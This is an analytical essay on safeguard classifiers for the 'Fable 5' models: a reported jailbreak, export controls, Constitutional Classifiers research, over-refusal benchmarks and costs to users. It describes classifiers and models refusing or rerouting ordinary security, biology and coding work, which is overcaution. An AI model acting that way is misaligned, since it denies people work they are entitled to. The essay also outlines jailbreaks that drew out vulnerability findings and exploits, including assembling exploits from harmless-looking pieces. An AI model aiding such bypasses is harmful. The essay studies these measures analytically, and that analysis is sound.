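By three days after Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers had reported a way around the model's safeguards, which bears on the claim that a narrow bypass reaches only low-risk material. According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would essentially halt all new releases if it became the industry standard.

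Security professionals objected too. SC Media reported that a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, the signatories accepted that these models can find vulnerabilities and write working exploits, but said other models can too. They were objecting to the export ban rather than Anthropic's margin, though the same point counts against blocking low-risk work.

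Accounts differ on how serious the bypass was. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the margin. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a different account, in which Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model.

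Anthropic's test is good evidence that the reported outputs were harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is harmless, because a model that completes an easy task may also be able to complete a hard one. To settle this, someone would have to try the same technique on dangerous tasks, and Anthropic's post reports no such results.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again.

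Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. It also admits that the new classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more.

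The extra false positives in everyday coding may be justified if the bypass opened the model's full abilities. But if Anthropic's account is right, the new classifier mostly blocks work that was never dangerous, and it sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. In that case, the extra false positives would have done more to restore access to Fable 5 than to prevent attacks.

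The episode also exposed a side effect of a wide margin. When a developer blocks harmless work, anyone who gets the model to do it anyway has technically broken the safeguards, and an outsider may not be able to tell this from a serious breach. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, intended to separate the two. The grade depends on how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily they could find it. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest grade, whatever its other scores. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw would get a serious grade if no other tool could find it yet, but it would get the lowest grade today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

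### Three ways to change an error rate

To block fewer benign requests, a developer can raise the blocking threshold, narrow the policy or improve the classifier. All three can produce the same reported drop in false positives, but they differ in how many attacks they stop.

Raising the threshold shrinks the margin and lets more harmful requests through, or at best the same number.

Narrowing the policy can lower the miss rate without making the guard more accurate, because it changes which requests count as harmful. Suppose a service receives 500 requests a day to find vulnerabilities, and its policy bans them all. The guard blocks 450 and misses 50, a miss rate of 10%. The developer then decides to allow the 400 requests that other tools could answer, and the guard blocks 95 of the remaining 100. The miss rate is now 5%, but under the old policy the guard would be missing 405 of the 500.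 Narrowing the policy may well be the right decision if the old one banned harmless requests.

Under the same policy, only a better classifier can reduce either over-blocking or missed attacks without increasing the other. It might learn from better examples or use information that the old one lacked.

Real updates tend to combine these. For the August biology update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's written rules to exempt benign uses, produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The company checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from greater accuracy.

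### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. For example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes training prompts and answers for each item, and software then translates, rewords and disguises them to add variety. One classifier learns to judge the user's input, and another checks the response as the main model writes it.

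The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it, and none got it to answer all ten target questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is too much for a usable product.

An improved version covering the same weapons refused about 1.7% of traffic, and fewer of the testers' attacks succeeded against it. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new version, because the testers had designed their attacks for the prototype. Sharma and colleagues had also changed several things at once, expanding the list of permitted content, resetting the thresholds and adding more varied training data.

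Another version used the same methods but covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of attacks kept out of training from 86% to under 5%, and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The narrower policy probably explains part of the drop from 1.7%.

To choose the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues limited false positives in three kinds of test conversation, then picked the settings that caught the most attacks within those limits. This avoids having to quantify the harm of a missed attack, though someone still has to choose the limits. They also held the false positive rate fixed while varying the training, and found that larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of rewording all generally improved detection. This is the paper's clearest evidence that missed attacks can be reduced without increasing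 false positives.

### The 2026 successor

The original system had a blind spot, because its classifiers judged the prompt and the response separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, rebuilt it in three stages:

1. An "exchange" classifier reads the response together with the prompt that produced it.
2. To save computing, a smaller classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one.
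3. In the final system, a probe on the main model's internal activations does the screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. A second classifier then judges those exchanges, and the system combines its score with the probe's.

The table compares these with a reconstruction of the older design. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

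| System | Live traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 |

Each new system refused less traffic than the older design and had a lower rate of serious vulnerabilities. The final system's advantage over the two before it is less clear, because it also refused more traffic than they did. The final system improved most on cost.

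The vulnerability counts are small. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The protected models also differed between tests, and the questions and payments changed over time. Testers in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

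A successful attack can also make the model less capable. One attack technique cut Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find techniques that preserve more of the model's ability.

Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38% in 2025, but the two rates were measured under different policies and on different samples of traffic. Compared with the reconstructed older design, the drop is about a third. The 0.05% also includes any harmful requests that the system was right to refuse, so the share of traffic wrongly refused could be lower.

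Part of the improvement comes from letting the screening stage flag many harmless exchanges, which most honest users never notice. The system refuses about one in 110 of the exchanges that the probe passes on.

The probe's training also discourages false alarms. It averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so a single alarming word is less likely to stop a response. The loss gives extra weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm, so it penalizes confident false alarms in harmless conversations especially heavily. The probe still flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

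Fable 5 launched about five months after the paper, with classifiers that Anthropic describes as an extension of its earlier ones, yet they triggered in up to 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of requests, because a session contains many requests. But at 0.05% per request, a session of 20 requests would trigger a refusal only about 1% of the time. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Anthropic had expanded coverage from a few kinds of weapons to most of biology and chemistry, offensive cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model.

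## What false positives cost users

When a company reports how often its classifiers intervene, the figure combines correct and mistaken blocks and doesn't show how the mistaken ones affected users. Researchers can measure three things: how often a model or guard rejects harmless prompts in a benchmark, how often a classifier intervenes in live traffic, and how much users lose through wasted time, worse answers, abandoned work and reduced trust. There is plenty of evidence on the first, some on the second and very little on the third.

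### Benchmarks of harmless prompts

XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) pairs harmless prompts that sound alarming with unsafe ones, so a model can't do well just by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the safe prompts outright. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound suspicious. Language models generated these by rewriting harmful requests. Models that rejected more of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench also tended to reject more of the harmless ones.

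Main models now rarely refuse prompts of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports an internal test that used benign prompts on sensitive subjects and a matching set of harmful prompts, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table shows how often each model got them wrong, both through the API with no standing instructions and on claude.ai, where the instructions include safety guidance.

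| Model | Benign prompts refused, API | Benign prompts refused, claude.ai | Harmful prompts mishandled, API | Harmful prompts mishandled, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |

The safety guidance removed most of Fable 5.1's errors on harmful prompts, but it also made the model refuse about one benign prompt in 300. Anthropic grades answers to harmful prompts strictly. Many of the answers it marked as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail.

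These over-refusal rates cover only the main model, because Anthropic ran the test without its production classifiers. A Fable user's prompts also go through the classifiers, which can be much more likely to block harmless requests. Every guard in Li and Zhan's comparison blocked more than half of XSTest's safe prompts. A developer could therefore report almost no over-refusal for a product that often blocks harmless questions.

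### Anthropic's figures for live traffic

Anthropic has published more about Fable's interventions than about those of its earlier models, but almost every figure measures something different. At launch, it said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. A session with one fallback and a session with 30 count the same in that figure. The later figures are all percentage reductions.

| Date in 2026 | Reported figure | What it counts | Compared with |
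|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Under 5% | Sessions with at least one fallback, on any topic | Nothing: this is a level |
| 30 June | More flags, no number given | Benign requests in routine coding and debugging | Fable 5 at launch |
| 7 August | Down about 85% | Biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products | The earlier biology classifier |
| 1 September | Down about 60% | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session, with Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 |
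| 9 November | Down about 55% | Blocks on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork, with Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 |

The reductions of 85%, 60% and 55% can't be multiplied together to find the current fallback rate, because the August reduction applies only to biology and the September one only to cybersecurity. Multiplying the remaining 15%, 40% and 45% would wrongly give 2.7% of the original 5%, or about one session in 740.

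The breakdown of the November figure helps show the size of the error. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If nearly all blocks belong to those two topics, an overall fall of 55% means that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. An even split at launch would lead to roughly that mix by September. The table follows 1,000 launch-day fallbacks, assuming that even split.

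| | Biology | Cybersecurity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| After the August change | 75 | 500 | 575 |
| After the September change | 75 | 200 | 275 |
| After the November change | 45 | 80 | 125 |

On these made-up starting numbers, 125 fallbacks remain, whereas multiplying the percentages would leave 27. Even 125 is only an illustration, because the calculation applies a reduction from Claude Code to every product, leaves out the increase in flags at the end of June, and assumes that people kept asking the same things. It also can't be converted into a share of sessions. An update that cuts the fallbacks in one long session from ten to one removes 90% of them, but that session still counts as interrupted.

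Readers could also count the same improvement twice. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* listed 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions among the changes that came with Fable 5.1. But Anthropic says it released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, so the 85% figure probably refers to the August reduction.

OpenAI and Google do not seem to have published an equivalent series, so it is hard to say whether Fable's rates are unusual for a model of its ability. A lower rate at another company could mean a more accurate classifier, a narrower policy or a model that needs less guarding.

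### Fewer blocks and fewer false positives

A fall in blocks may reflect a narrower policy or a higher threshold rather than a better classifier. Users may also have stopped asking about subjects that trigger blocks.

The September figure, a 60% reduction, certainly includes the effect of a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company as saying that this change accounts for part of the reduction, but describes the whole reduction as a fall in false positives. Newsbricks' *Anthropic Launches Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 Models* also reports 60% fewer "false alarms".

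Suppose Fable 5 intervened 100 times and Fable 5.1 would intervene 40 times on the same traffic. If 30 of the 60 eliminated interventions were source-code searches that the old policy deliberately blocked, the classifier corrected at most 30 mistakes. The users who ran those searches benefited just as much, but the policy change didn't make the classifier any better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic has not said how much of the actual 60% reduction came from the policy change.

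A separate test in the system card gives better evidence that false positives fell. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the sessions that were purely defensive, such as patching known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Because the sample came from users of other models, it doesn't leave out people who stopped using Fable because of its blocks. But the result depends on the labelling model, which may misjudge the same kinds of sessions as the classifiers.

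Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, points out that it is also a mistake to treat the November reduction as the chance that one's own request will get through. An independent tester asked Fable 5.2 for a plan to harden an application against attack, and the request still went to Opus 4.8. For someone who does such work every day, a lower average may change very little.

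### Who gets blocked

A simple example shows how much an average can hide. Suppose 2% of users are blocked in 90% of their sessions and everyone else in 2%. If all users have the same number of sessions, the average is:

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 2% = 3.8%

That 2% of users accounts for nearly half of blocked sessions, yet the average stays below the 5% that Anthropic reported at launch.

Anthropic's own estimate for one safeguard suggests a similar concentration. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected its restriction on AI development to affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations were of average size, about 30% or more of their traffic would be affected. If they sent ten times as much traffic as the average organisation, the share would still be about 3%, or 100 times the overall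 rate.

Outside evaluators saw this unevenness in June. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, compiled the share of their tests that Fable 5 refused or handed to Opus 4.8.

| Test | Share refused or rerouted |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, ten tests of varied work | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long tasks for agents | About 35% |
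| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench, a programming test | 100% |

None of the evaluators was trying to do harm, but it doesn't follow that every reroute was a false positive. Anthropic meant to block dual-use biology whoever asked for it. The rates are still a fair picture of what an honest specialist met, and they range from slightly above the launch average to every single task. (They are shares of tasks, so a direct comparison with 5% of sessions is only rough.)

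Vals AI also published two versions of its scores, one in which Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused and one in which each refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% with this fallback and 55.6% without it. Opus 4.8 must therefore have correctly answered about 38% of the whole test. At most 44% of the questions could have been refused, so Opus 4.8, the weaker model, got at least 85% of the refused questions right. On Vals AI's overall index, the two versions were 75.1% and 74.9%, so a customer who looked only at the index would have missed the problem.

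For exam questions, fallback made a false positive nearly harmless. A chemistry student using the app would hardly have noticed the classifier. But if a company had built a chemistry tutor on the API without turning on fallback, the tutor would have returned no answer to a wrongly flagged question.

### The cost in worse answers

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their scores is close to a direct measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Newsbricks reports scores of 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Anthropic attributes the gap, in a footnote, to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

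If that is right, these were false positives in the strict sense. Leaving aside chance variation between runs, the safeguards must have changed the outcome of at least 5% of the tasks. They probably triggered on more, because Opus 4.8 would have solved some of the tasks it took over. The loss is also large compared with the performance gain users pay extra for. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the same test. Mythos 5.1 scored 8.6 points higher than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 scored 3.5 points higher, so the safeguards removed almost 60% of the gain.

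Long tasks are especially vulnerable to false positives because each step is another chance for a classifier error. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless step in 200. If the errors are independent, a task with ten steps has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, and a task with 200 steps has a 63% chance. In practice errors cluster, since the same file or phrase may set off the classifier repeatedly, which would concentrate the false flags in fewer tasks. Anthropic says Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task, so false positives are most likely to interrupt the tasks where that lead is largest.

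### Accounts from users

Several specialists described blocks that had little to do with plausible danger. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 rerouted routine incident response, detection and basic forensics work. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards just by using standard cancer terminology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task and notes that the over-blocking had become a running joke.

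Such accounts show that the classifiers wrongly blocked ordinary professional work, including work by the defenders and medical researchers whom Anthropic most wanted to help. They can't show how common the mistakes were, because people who don't get blocked have nothing to report. Most also date from June and July, before the company loosened its biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that blocks reduced users' trust in Anthropic. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users were convinced that the company had made it less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm found within a day that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Users had noticed worse answers but blamed the wrong cause. Evidently, not everyone saw the notices that accompany a switch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that in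 Claude Code the switch appeared in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so even professional evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users also wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His company benefits when customers use several suppliers, so his comment is only weak evidence that customers left, and it doesn't show how many did.

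Controlled studies of refusals are rarer, and they mostly measure opinions. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng and colleagues had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. People's perceptions depended heavily on the form of the response and little on the user's actual motive. Giving general information without actionable detail reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. This supports partial help over blocking where both are safe enough. But these ratings don't measure lost work, and the study did not test switching users to a weaker model, either silently or with notice.

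### What the published figures leave out

As with the August biology update, the most important gap is the lack of a miss rate on live traffic for the same version of the classifier as the reported fall in blocks.

In Anthropic's internal test of harmful cybersecurity requests, Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially every example. This is reassuring about plain requests, but a test on which a classifier gets full marks can't show whether a later version has become slightly worse on harder ones. Tests with active attackers are more informative. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against an automated attacker with 400 calls per attempt. Another automated attacker, built by the security company Gray Swan, tried to extract useful information on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and succeeded on two of the dual-use ones.

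Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits for known vulnerabilities. It got none from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it got an exploit by collecting harmless-looking pieces from Fable 5.1 and having a less capable model supply the critical steps. A miss rate for single requests would not capture these failures, because the policy allowed each request.

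Pogorelec reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. If they are, the 55% reduction reflects a gain in accuracy, a change in policy or both. However, that statement is weaker evidence than two error rates reported side by side.

The gap exists partly because counting misses takes so much labeling. In the earlier example of a million requests, the classifier passed about 989,000, of which 50 were harmful, or about one in 20,000. A reviewer would have to label about 400,000 randomly chosen passed requests to find 20 misses. Sampling more heavily from requests with middling scores would reduce the work, but it would overlook attacks that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

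Mistaken blocks are much easier to count, because blocked requests are a small and separate group. Labelling a random sample of 400 would show what share were benign to within about five percentage points. A developer could publish that share for each topic, along with the number of blocks per thousand requests and the proportion of users who account for half of all blocks. These statistics would replace most of the guesswork about the Fable figures without helping an attacker choose a wording.

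A log of blocks doesn't record whether the person finished the job, so measuring harm to users requires a different kind of study. Anthropic could randomly assign vetted professionals to Fable or Mythos and compare how much work they complete, how long it takes and how many stop using the product. These professionals would know better than most users how to rephrase a blocked request, so the study would probably understate the harm to everyone else.
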